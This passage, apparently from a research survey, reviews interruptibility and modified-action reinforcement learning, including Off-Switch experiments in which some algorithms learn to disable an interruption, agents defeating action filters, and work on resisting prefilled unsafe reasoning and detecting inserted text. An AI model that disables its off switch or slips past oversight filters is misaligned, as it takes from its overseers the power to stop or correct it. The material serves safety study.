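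Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states. The learner can stay in the first and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second and earn 1 per step. In the second state, however, an interruption can force an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay.

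The guarantee for Q-learning requires that some interruptions fail, because the learner must keep trying every action. In one schedule used in the proofs, an interruption at step $t$ takes effect with probability $\theta=1-1/\log t$, so after a million steps about 7% of interruptions have no effect. A program that replaces every attempt to stop thinking breaks this condition, just as it makes importance weighting fail. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

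### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the problem to almost any edit. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. They define a modified-action Markov decision process by adding a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$.

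In the earlier stop example, a program that replaces every stop with "Wait" lowers the probability of stopping from 0.80 to 0 and raises the probability of writing "Wait" from 0.01 to 0.81, while the probability of going on stays at 0.19. The model also covers inserted sentences, since $P_A$ can ignore the policy at those positions. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, for example when a supervisor inspects a network's internal activations before letting it act.

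Without edits, several different learning objectives have the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives come apart when $P_A$ changes actions.

Direct reward maximization looks for the policy that earns the most total reward in practice. Evolution strategies, for example, try slightly different policies and move towards those that earn more. Because the reward is earned with the edits in place, the best policy by this standard is the one that does best under those edits.

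Q-learning instead looks for a solution to

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. $P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, so its solution is the best policy for a world without edits.

Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of a sampled next action. Virtual Sarsa samples that action from the learner's policy, the same change that makes Sarsa safely interruptible, and its solution is again the best unedited policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its estimates correctly include future edits. But it then chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$, which is the value of $a$ if $a$ is executed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the present action will be edited.

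An invented example shows how all three outcomes differ. A program replaces the end-of-thinking token with "Wait" if the policy has written fewer than 500 tokens. The policy's first token commits it either to a direct solution, which takes 300 tokens, or to a solution with a check, which takes 700 and succeeds 70% of the time. At the end of a direct solution, stopping would succeed 80% of the time if the program allowed it, but a forced "Wait" leads the policy to reconsider its solution, and it then succeeds only 60% of the time. The policy can also choose to keep writing until it passes 500 tokens, which succeeds 75% of the time. The program lets a few early stops through, enough for the learner to discover their value but too few to affect these figures.

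| Learner | First choice | After 300 tokens of a direct solution | Edited return | Unedited return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximization | Direct | Keep writing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Direct | Try to stop | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Empirical Sarsa | With a check | Try to stop | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa perform worst while the program is running and best once it is gone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes a similar drawback in control systems, where a safety filter replaces a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. If the best command overall is dangerous, the safe command nearest to it may not be the best safe command.

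### Two ways of adapting

A learner can adapt to edits of its actions by steering towards states where the edits are less frequent or less harmful. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. In the example, the policy can choose the solution with a check because that solution will be past 500 tokens when the policy would end it.

A learner can also change its current choice so that the edit doesn't happen, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial policy incentive. For example, after 300 tokens of a direct solution, the policy can write another sentence instead of the end-of-thinking token, so the program has nothing to replace. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

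The word "adversarial" doesn't imply any intention. An incentive of this kind means only that the learning objective ranks one policy above another.

Direct reward maximization has both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither. Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an editor changes action 3 to a bad action only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes chooses another action, action 3 looks best, so the learner should always choose it. Once it does, the edits begin and the estimated value of action 3 falls below that of action 1, so no policy is optimal under the value estimates it produces.

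### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small environments that test for opposite virtues. In Off-Switch, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can detour to press a button that disables the interruption, but the designers want it to ignore the button.

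In Whisky-Gold, the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and can collect another 5 on the way by drinking whisky. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. Here the designers want the agent to take these edits to its actions into account and avoid the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on Off-Switch and on a smaller version of Whisky-Gold in which the random moves tend to lead away from the gold.

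| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The captions to the training plots list 15 runs per algorithm, but the appendix lists 10, with each algorithm's final behaviour the same in all ten. Virtual Sarsa was less stable during training on Off-Switch, where individual runs switched between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed. In a third environment, where a supervisor's interventions depend on how the policy behaves in a simulation, only the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, and it needed far more data than the other algorithms.

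No algorithm behaves as the designers want in both environments, because each one either takes the edits into account or ignores them, and the right response depends on whether the edits will continue.

#### On-policy and off-policy

Leike and colleagues explained their own results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. They trained Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method. Each agent had 20 runs of a million steps, and they dropped the worst quarter. In Off-Switch, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update rule avoided it. (They left A2C out of Whisky-Gold because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.)

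Langlois and Everitt's experiments contradict this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since its update samples the next action from the current policy, yet it learns the same behaviour as off-policy Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they satisfy different objectives and can learn different policies. The learned behaviour depends on whether the learning target includes the effects of the executed actions.

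Two details in Leike and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained Rainbow with one-step returns because with three-step returns it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step return adds up rewards from the executed actions, so it includes some of the harm done by the random moves. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch also depended on a change to the code, so that the software recorded the executed action for updates rather than the one the agent proposed.

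If the software records the proposed action, the learner treats the edit as part of the environment's response. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would then learn to avoid the whisky. A designer could get the desired behaviour in both environments by recording executed actions in one and proposed actions in the other. This works only if the edit depends on what the policy would do in the current state, not on what it would do in other states.

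### What follows for GRPO

None of these proofs covers GRPO, so we have to infer its behaviour. GRPO scores the complete rollout as executed, edits included, and doesn't separately estimate what an unedited choice would have been worth. In this respect it is closer to direct reward maximization than to Q-learning. If the loss credits every token the policy sampled, including those the program removed, the earlier derivation implies that training follows the gradient of the edited return, apart from GRPO's usual approximations. Training should therefore favour both ways of adapting.

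Masking a replaced token removes only the direct credit for the choice that triggered the edit. Earlier tokens still receive credit, so the policy can still learn to produce text where edits reduce the reward less.

In the example with the 500-token minimum, suppose the policy starts a direct solution half the time and, 300 tokens into one, tries to stop with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps writing. The baseline is the edited return, 0.665. The table gives the gradients on the logits for starting a direct solution and for stopping early.

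| Treatment | Start a direct solution | Stop after 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Credit every sampled token | −0.0175 | −0.0120 |
| Mask the replaced stop | −0.0175 | −0.0068 |
| For comparison: gradient of the unedited return | +0.0225 | +0.0040 |

The program reverses the sign of both gradients. With or without the mask, training makes direct solutions less likely, even though they would be better with the program switched off. The mask only reduces how strongly training discourages stopping.

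Masked GRPO thus looks somewhat like Empirical Sarsa, which accounts for edits to future actions but not to the current one. However, Empirical Sarsa has access to the value of a real stop, and GRPO has no information about that value if the program replaces every early stop.

Crediting the executed "Wait" to the policy, as in Rainbow's remedy, would not make GRPO ignore the edits. Q-learning can learn an action's value regardless of who chose it, but a policy gradient can't, which is why crediting the executed action to the policy gave the wrong gradient in the earlier stop example.

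#### Evidence from other policy gradients

A2C's behaviour in Off-Switch is the most relevant experimental result. The agent presses the button well before it reaches the cell where the interruption happens, so it is steering towards a state with fewer edits. A2C is closely related to GRPO, but it learns its baseline with a network, and here it was trained on a grid of at most a few dozen cells.

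Langlois and Everitt's appendix tests REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, in only one unusual setting. The agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the editor favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. Over 100 runs, REINFORCE put about half its probability on the best action and half on the middle one. It averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa and +0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms, but they leave a full description to future work.

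This result is weak evidence about budget forcing. The editor in the test uses the policy's probabilities, which violates the gradient derivation's assumption that the editor doesn't depend on the weights. A program that only checks the text for an end-of-thinking token satisfies that assumption.

Control theory offers a closer match. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating a safety filter as part of the world with treating it as part of the policy. It proves that the two give identical updates when commands are sampled randomly and the value of each state is estimated by a learned model. It also cites a result by Gros and colleagues that the gradient is unbiased if the learner credits the command it sampled and measures the advantage with the filter in place. This agrees with the derivation for replaced tokens, though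 the commands are continuous and the analysis leaves out clipped methods such as PPO.

#### Choices with the same outcome

A filter often maps many unsafe commands to the same safe one. Those unsafe commands then all earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer the learner toward the mildest. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy was still choosing commands outside the safe set after 50 updates, and even the corrected commands were worse than the best safe command.

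A forced "Wait" creates the same ambiguity. In the earlier case where "Wait" leads to success 90% of the time, the text and reward are the same whether the policy tries to stop or writes "Wait" unprompted. A policy that always tries to stop and one that always writes "Wait" therefore both have an edited return of 0.9. When the editing program is removed, the first policy's return drops to 0.5 and the second's stays at 0.9.

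Training favours the action that the policy already attempts more often. The gradient is +0.0304 on the stop logit and +0.0004 on the "Wait" logit, because the policy initially tries to stop 80 times as often as it tries to write "Wait". If a language model behaves like this small example, it will learn to depend on the forced "Wait", even though there is an equally good policy that doesn't.

A common remedy in control is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The penalty often grows with the distance between the chosen command and the safe one. Tokens have no obvious distance, so a language-model trainer would probably use a fixed penalty. In this example, any positive penalty makes writing "Wait" better than trying to stop, but the first update makes stopping less likely only if the penalty exceeds 0.19. As Markgraf and colleagues note, the penalty also changes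 the objective. A large one could teach the policy to avoid edits that would have helped it.

### Where the theory stops applying

Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a learner that tries every entry infinitely often. A language model almost never sees the same long text twice, and it uses the same weights for all texts, so what it learns from edited rollouts can affect its behavior on prompts where no edit ever happens. A table wouldn't allow this. Leike and colleagues used small neural networks, so their results don't depend on a table, but they too tested only tiny environments.

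The theorems also describe only the end point of learning, and a policy may still be far from it after a few hundred updates. In the example with the 500-token minimum, the best edited policy starts a direct solution and keeps writing. But direct solutions get more reward than checked ones only if the policy tries to stop early less than a third of the time, and at the start it does so 80% of the time. Training would therefore first make direct solutions less common, which leaves the policy fewer chances to learn to keep writing. Training may reach the best policy very late, or not at all in a run of practical length.

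Rare edits give a learner little reason to adapt. In that example, trying to stop remains the best choice unless the program replaces more than a quarter of early stops. If it replaced 1% of them, the success rate after an early stop would drop from 0.8 to 0.798. With rewards of 0 and 1, it would take about 80,000 rollouts of each kind just to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference.

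Unpredictable edits also limit adaptation, because the policy can't avoid an edit that is equally likely whatever it writes. It can still learn to write text that an edit harms less, for example by giving a provisional answer early in case its thinking gets cut off.

Few researchers have tried to apply these ideas to language models. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) points out that work on interruptibility has focused less on deliberation in language, where an agent has to judge whether an intervention helps or hinders. Its method penalizes a collaborator based on a comparison with a counterfactual policy, instead of using a learning rule that ignores edits.

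A state incentive could explain the shorter uncut reasoning that Zavidnyi and colleagues measured, but so could a general preference for brevity.

The algorithms differ only in how they value choices that come before an edit or trigger one. Once foreign text is in the context, all of them train the model toward the continuation that earns the most reward from there, even if that continuation contradicts the text.

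## Can training teach a model to override reasoning inserted into its output?

A model whose thinking begins with another model's words tends to continue in the same direction, whether that direction is good or bad. Peng and colleagues measured this before developing RECAP, their method for training models to override flawed reasoning. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test to five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and started each model's thinking with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was safe, and the table gives the percentage that were.

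| Inserted reasoning | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| From the 1.5B model, the least safe | 13.3 | 20.8 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 35.1 |
| From the 32B model, the safest | 51.1 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.4 |

Peng and colleagues report that reasoning from the least safe model lowered the average score of the other four by 36.4%, while reasoning from the safest model raised the other scores by 91.7%. The second figure averages each model's relative change, and most of it comes from the smallest model, whose score more than tripled. The average score rose 45%, from 43.9 to 63.8. The same reasoning, from the 32B model, lowered the score of a safer model, Qwen3-4B, from 95.2 alone to 84.4 when it continued from that text.

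The pattern was similar in mathematics. On MATH-500, reasoning from the smallest model lowered the largest model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%, and reasoning from the largest raised the smallest model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%. All five models scored between 91% and 93% when given the largest model's reasoning, possibly because it contained most of the solution.

But models don't follow every insertion. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested fifteen open models that had no special training to resist insertions. The test interrupted each model's solution with the model's own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that every model could solve alone, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. The strongest model at mathematics, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%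 of the time. The distraction did the most harm when it came at the very start, before the model had restated the question.

Li and Goyal also gave ten of the models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The models then solved about 27% of these problems, but 19% of the inserted openings already contained the correct answer, so the reasoning itself seems to have helped little. The models sometimes rejected a correct answer already in their thinking and went on to a wrong one.

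### How RECAP rewards an override

RECAP inserts reasoning that supports the wrong response. For a harmful request, the inserted reasoning comes from a model with weak safety training and supports complying. For a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, it supports refusing. The policy then writes the rest of the reasoning and an answer, sixteen times for each prompt.

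Other models score only the final answer, for safety or helpfulness, so the reward does not directly depend on the inserted text. The loss masks the inserted words. A continuation that follows the inserted text usually gets a low reward and one that rejects it gets a high reward, so training makes rejecting it more likely.

Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They inserted 500 words of flawed reasoning into the model's output for half of the requests and nothing for the mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained on the same prompts without insertions, using DAPO, the GRPO variant that RECAP also uses. All scores are averages over three runs.

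| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, ordinary RL | 8B, RECAP | 14B, untrained | 14B, ordinary RL | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| XSTest (harmless requests answered) | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
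| MATH-500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without insertions in training, accounts for about two thirds of the 8B model's improvement on tests with unsafe reasoning inserted. Li and Goyal found a similar effect in mathematics, where ordinary GRPO raised two small models' recovery from distraction by 15 to 29 points. They suggest that models practise recovering during reinforcement learning because their own attempts sometimes go wrong. RECAP provides much more of that practice.

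The WildJailbreak scores matter more for ordinary use, because nobody inserts reasoning in that test. The 8B model scored almost 16 points higher with RECAP than with ordinary training. It also answered more of the harmless requests, so it wasn't just refusing everything. The gain doesn't seem to depend on the automatic judge, since three human raters scored 250 answers and found 92.8% safe with RECAP and 82.0% with ordinary training.

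The skill also carried over to text from a model that wasn't the source of the training insertions. Those came from the 7B model, while the test insertions came from the 1.5B model. The two models are closely related, but Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with insertions from a small Llama model. It scored 99.68 on the test with inserted reasoning, about the same as when the training insertions came from the 7B Qwen model.

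Supervised training on the same data worked much less well, leaving the 8B model at 57.51 when unsafe reasoning was present. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct themselves, even when the errors covered a range of plausible mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens recoveries that the policy produces itself.

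Training can teach a model to override inserted reasoning only if the model sometimes recovers from it. The untrained 8B model already gave safe answers to 45% of the requests with unsafe reasoning inserted, so training had many successes to reinforce. In other cases there may be none. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled solutions from the point just before they went wrong. Some then reached the correct answer, but others failed however the model continued.

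### Helpful text taught less than harmful text

Peng and colleagues then varied the insertions while training the 8B model on safety and helpfulness alone. The source of the inserted text made the largest difference. On WildJailbreak, the model scored 89.50 after training with unsafe reasoning and 63.40 with no insertions. Inserting safe reasoning at the start of the thinking made training on harmful requests far less effective than inserting nothing, and the model scored only 33.85.

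Peng and colleagues conclude that the model exploits safe text for reward without learning to correct unsafe reasoning. Its training reward is high only because the safe text already contains the decision to refuse, but the model need not have learned to depend on that text. It seems to have learned too little rather than something harmful. With safe text in place, nearly every rollout should earn a high reward, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are uniformly high. The mask also leaves out the opening of the thinking, where the model would have to recognize the danger itself. On StrongREJECT without insertions, the model trained on safe text scored 71.88, well below ordinary training (97.44) but above the untrained model (57.83).

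The share of harmful requests with unsafe insertions, and the length of those insertions, had smaller effects:

| Unsafe insertions in training | StrongREJECT, reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| In 25% of harmful requests | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| In 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| In 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| In 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |
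| 500 words long | 98.39 | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| 700 words long | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.80 |

Raising the share of harmful requests with inserted text from 75% to 100% slightly improved safety with insertions and reduced it without them, as reliance on the insertions would. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model that always starts from flawed text doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning on its own, which also fits the mask. But inserting text into every harmful request still gave slightly better jailbreak safety than inserting it into half of them, and only helpfulness was lower. If the rows for 50% and for 500 words both used the default settings, they describe the same condition and still differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak. The 5.4-point drop at 100% is therefore weak evidence of reliance.

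Lengthening the insertions from 500 to 700 words lowered most scores, most clearly those for helpfulness. But safety on Fortress, a second test of disguised requests, rose from 82.99 to 86.45.

Even after three rounds of reinserting the reasoning, the RECAP model responded safely to 97.44% of requests, compared with 69.65% for the model with ordinary training.

### Wrong openings for mathematics problems

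Correct prefixes helped in the POPE and PrefixRL experiments because the policy almost never solved the problems without them. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, a wrong prefix can restore the training signal. If a policy succeeds in 127 of 128 attempts, a group of sixteen attempts contains a failure only about 12% of the time. If a wrong prefix lowers the success rate to 50%, nearly every group contains both successes and failures.

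In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue from the opening part of failed solutions. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and selected the 2,147 problems with one to seven failures. For each selected problem, they took one failed solution and cut it at a point where about half the continuations succeeded.

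*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its wrong openings from a weaker model. It inserts up to half of a failed solution, masks it, and adjusts its length for each problem to aim for a 75% success rate. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed, or 87.5%, the next insertion grows by a fifth of the 12.5-point excess, which is 2.5% of the failed solution. In one example, the inserted text claims that 103 lies between 150 and 200. The trained policy starts again from the original condition, lists the nine valid numbers and gets the right sum.

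Both methods improved accuracy on tests with nothing inserted. The table compares them with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Wrong openings in training | Model | Unaided tests | Ordinary RL | With wrong openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenoiseRL | Qwen3-4B | Average of five | 39.6 | 42.2 |
| DenoiseRL | Qwen3-8B | Average of five | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Average of five | 40.7 | 44.5 |

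Four of the five DenoiseRL tests cover mathematics, and the fifth covers general reasoning. On the mathematics tests alone, the smaller model gained 3.4 points and the larger gained 1.3. The approach also worked in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where a weaker model's wrong actions replaced the wrong reasoning. Success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 79.9% to 88.1%.

When Xu, Xiao and colleagues instead inserted correct openings from the weak model, the scores fell to 36.6 and 39.6, below those from ordinary GRPO. This agrees with the safety results. The policy was already capable of solving the problems, so correct openings probably made them too easy for it to learn much.

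*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment, which trained a model on a mixture of ordinary problems and problems whose solutions began with a single flawed step. The model solved 41% of ordinary problems, the same as with plain GRPO. With a flawed step inserted, it solved 24%, compared with 19% with plain GRPO and 20% before training. The test had only 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the differences on problems with a flawed step could easily be chance.

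In RECAP, inserting text into every harmful request may have made the model somewhat less safe when nothing was inserted. Kim and colleagues inserted text into every training problem and still improved accuracy without insertions. Adding the harder MATH problems without insertions lowered their average from 44.5 to 42.3. The difference between the two studies may come from their starting models. Kim and colleagues' model could already begin a good solution to each training problem, while RECAP's 8B model, before RECAP training, gave safe answers to only 24% of disguised harmful requests and still had to learn how to begin a safe answer.

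### Judging, detecting or reconsidering

A policy could earn the reward in these experiments in at least three ways. It could judge whether the inserted reasoning is sound, detect that it did not write the text and ignore it, or learn to routinely reconsider whatever it has written so far.

Detecting foreign text can't fully explain the results, because the RECAP model also reconsidered its reasoning more often when nothing was inserted. On WildJailbreak prompts without insertions, it did so in 74.2% of its answers, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. When reasoning was inserted, Peng and colleagues found that in 69% of cases the model wrote more than a quarter of its own thinking before first reconsidering, which suggests that it doesn't simply react to the point where the foreign text ends. This timing is weaker evidence than the result without insertions, since a model could notice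 the change of author and respond later.

The WildJailbreak figures and some of the DenoiseRL results are consistent with a habit of reconsidering. Training with openings made of random tokens, which contain no argument to judge, gave an average of 40.5, about a third of the way from ordinary GRPO to the full method. That 0.9-point gain could be noise. Responses in DenoiseRL training were also 1.89 times as long as with GRPO, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning doesn't explain RECAP's gains, since its 14B model used 367 thinking tokens per WildJailbreak answer, compared with 349 for the model with ordinary training.

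A habit of reconsidering during thinking doesn't explain all the results either. Peng and colleagues also replaced the 8B model's entire thinking with unsafe reasoning, so it could write only the answer. Its answers were still safe 98.08% of the time, compared with 70.29% after ordinary training. The policy may have judged the reasoning and rejected it, or it may have learned to base its answer on the request and rely less on the thinking. Both explanations predict the same score here, but their predictions would differ on a problem where the thinking is correct and the model needs it.

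RECAP's training data discourage a policy from refusing after every insertion, because it would lose reward on harmless requests, where the inserted text argues for refusal. But a policy could still succeed on both harmful and harmless requests by doing the opposite of what the inserted text recommends.

### What happens to correct insertions?

Training only on wrong insertions does not reward a policy for telling them apart from correct ones. Suppose that after an insertion the policy can either build on the text or start over. Building on it succeeds 90% of the time if the text is correct and 10% if it is wrong. Starting over succeeds 50% of the time in both cases.

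| Policy | Only wrong insertions | Half wrong, half correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always build on the text | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always start over | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge the text, then choose | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If every insertion is wrong, a policy that judges the inserted text gets no more reward than one that always starts over, because none of that text is worth keeping. RECAP's prompts without insertions may supply some incentive to judge, because the policy's own opening is often sound and starting over would waste it. That incentive carries over to insertions only to the extent that the policy treats inserted text and its own text alike.

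Kim and colleagues tested correct openings directly. They chose 131 MATH-500 problems that every model in the comparison solved on some attempts and failed on others, and had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own solutions. The table shows how often the continuations were correct.

| Training | Nothing inserted | Wrong opening | Correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
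| Same problems, nothing inserted | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Other problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong openings, cut for a 50% success rate | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Wrong openings, cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

A wrong opening lowered the score of the model trained at the 50% success rate by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. A correct opening raised it by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0. The trained model started from a higher score than the untrained model but finished lower when given a correct opening, so a ceiling on its scores can't explain the smaller gain. Learning to override wrong text also made the model benefit less from correct text, though it still made some use of it.

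The best comparison is with the model trained on medium problems, because the two are almost equally accurate when nothing is inserted. By these figures, training on wrong openings gives higher accuracy as long as fewer than about 61% of the insertions are correct. Above that, as when most inserted text comes from a reliable source, the model trained on medium problems does better.

The test is limited as evidence about edits because each model continued from its own earlier solutions, so the text was already in its own style. Also, if the trained model spends more of a solution checking its work, the first 30% of its correct solutions may contain less progress. That would shrink the benefit of starting from them even if the model never rejected a correct step. Giving every model the same correct openings would separate these explanations. The experiment also tested only one small model,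 and only on mathematics.

These methods reward a good final answer rather than resistance to edits, and the policy learns to override inserted text because that text leads to a bad answer. When an insertion helps, as with a good hint or a "Wait" that exposes a mistake, the same learning rule rewards using it. RECAP's comparison shows how much the content of the text matters, since safe and unsafe text in the same place had opposite effects on later safety. The weaker use of correct openings suggests that the policy also learns to correct some text that is already right. Peng and colleagues, Xu, Xiao and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether training also makes the policy override a forced stop or a forced "Wait".

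## Can models tell that text was inserted into their output?

A model can reject inserted reasoning because the reasoning is bad, without noticing that someone else wrote it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and resistance separately. A model detects an insertion if, when asked, it correctly reports that some of its earlier text was inserted. It resists the insertion if its final answer differs from the one the inserted text supports.

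Harmful text would blur this distinction, because a safety-trained model tends to reject it whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They put 1,527 questions to each model in seven wordings and kept only the questions that it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in one of three places:

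| Place | Inserted text | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reasoning that leans towards one option and breaks off mid-sentence | The rest of the thinking and the answer |
| Answer | About the first 25 words of an answer | The rest of the answer |
| Earlier turn | A complete answer to the question | A final choice, after the user asks for one |

The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. In the main tests, the model had written this text itself when instructed to favour a given option, so it could not use another author's style as a clue. After the model answered, it was asked whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to reply without reasoning. GPT-5 judged from the final answer whether the model had resisted the inserted text.

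### How often models noticed

Detection scores need to account for false alarms, since a model that always reports tampering would catch every insertion. Balanced accuracy does this by averaging the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of untouched texts that it accepts as its own. A model that always gives the same reply therefore scores 50%.

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting insertions in its thinking that argued against its usual choice. This score averages its accuracy on altered and untouched text. Since it never flagged untouched text, it must have caught about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of all the insertions. It also caught about 35% of altered answers, but only 9% of altered earlier turns.

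These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. Under the strongest questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered thinking. Letting the model reason before it replied gave a balanced accuracy of 96%, against 72% for the standard question in the same comparison. Asking whether the model had written every word, without mentioning tampering, always did worse than the standard question. The 35% rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on what Opus 4.5 can detect.

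Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of altered thinking under the standard question, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. Some of those models did flag insertions when the style changed enough. Gemma flagged 96% of insertions written in cutesy internet slang, but only 1% of those in capital letters.

Newer models have appeared since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6 in susceptibility to prefills. Susceptibility here means whether a model goes along with the inserted text, which is closer to resistance than to detecting the insertion.

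### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all combinations of model, place and direction, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and the resistance rate was only 0.08. For Opus 4.5, the two measures disagreed in about a third of trials or more:

| Place | Flagged the text but followed it | Resisted the text but didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 28% | 12% |
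| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The low correlation is between rates across conditions, so flagging and resisting can still be related within one condition. Based on the table and the totals for altered thinking, Opus 4.5 both flagged and resisted about 24% of the insertions. It therefore resisted roughly two thirds of the insertions it flagged and under 40% of the others.

That link could run in either direction, because the model is asked about authorship only after it answers. In one example, the inserted thinking leans towards saltwater and the model answers "Freshwater". The model later cites this contradiction as evidence of tampering, but the contradiction exists only because the model resisted the inserted thinking. A correct report afterwards therefore doesn't show that the model recognized the inserted text while it was writing.

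To separate the causes, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted text, each in its own style, while keeping its argument. The table gives odds ratios for Opus 4.5. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Change to the inserted text | Odds of detection multiplied by | Odds of resistance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's style | 4.7 | 1.6 |
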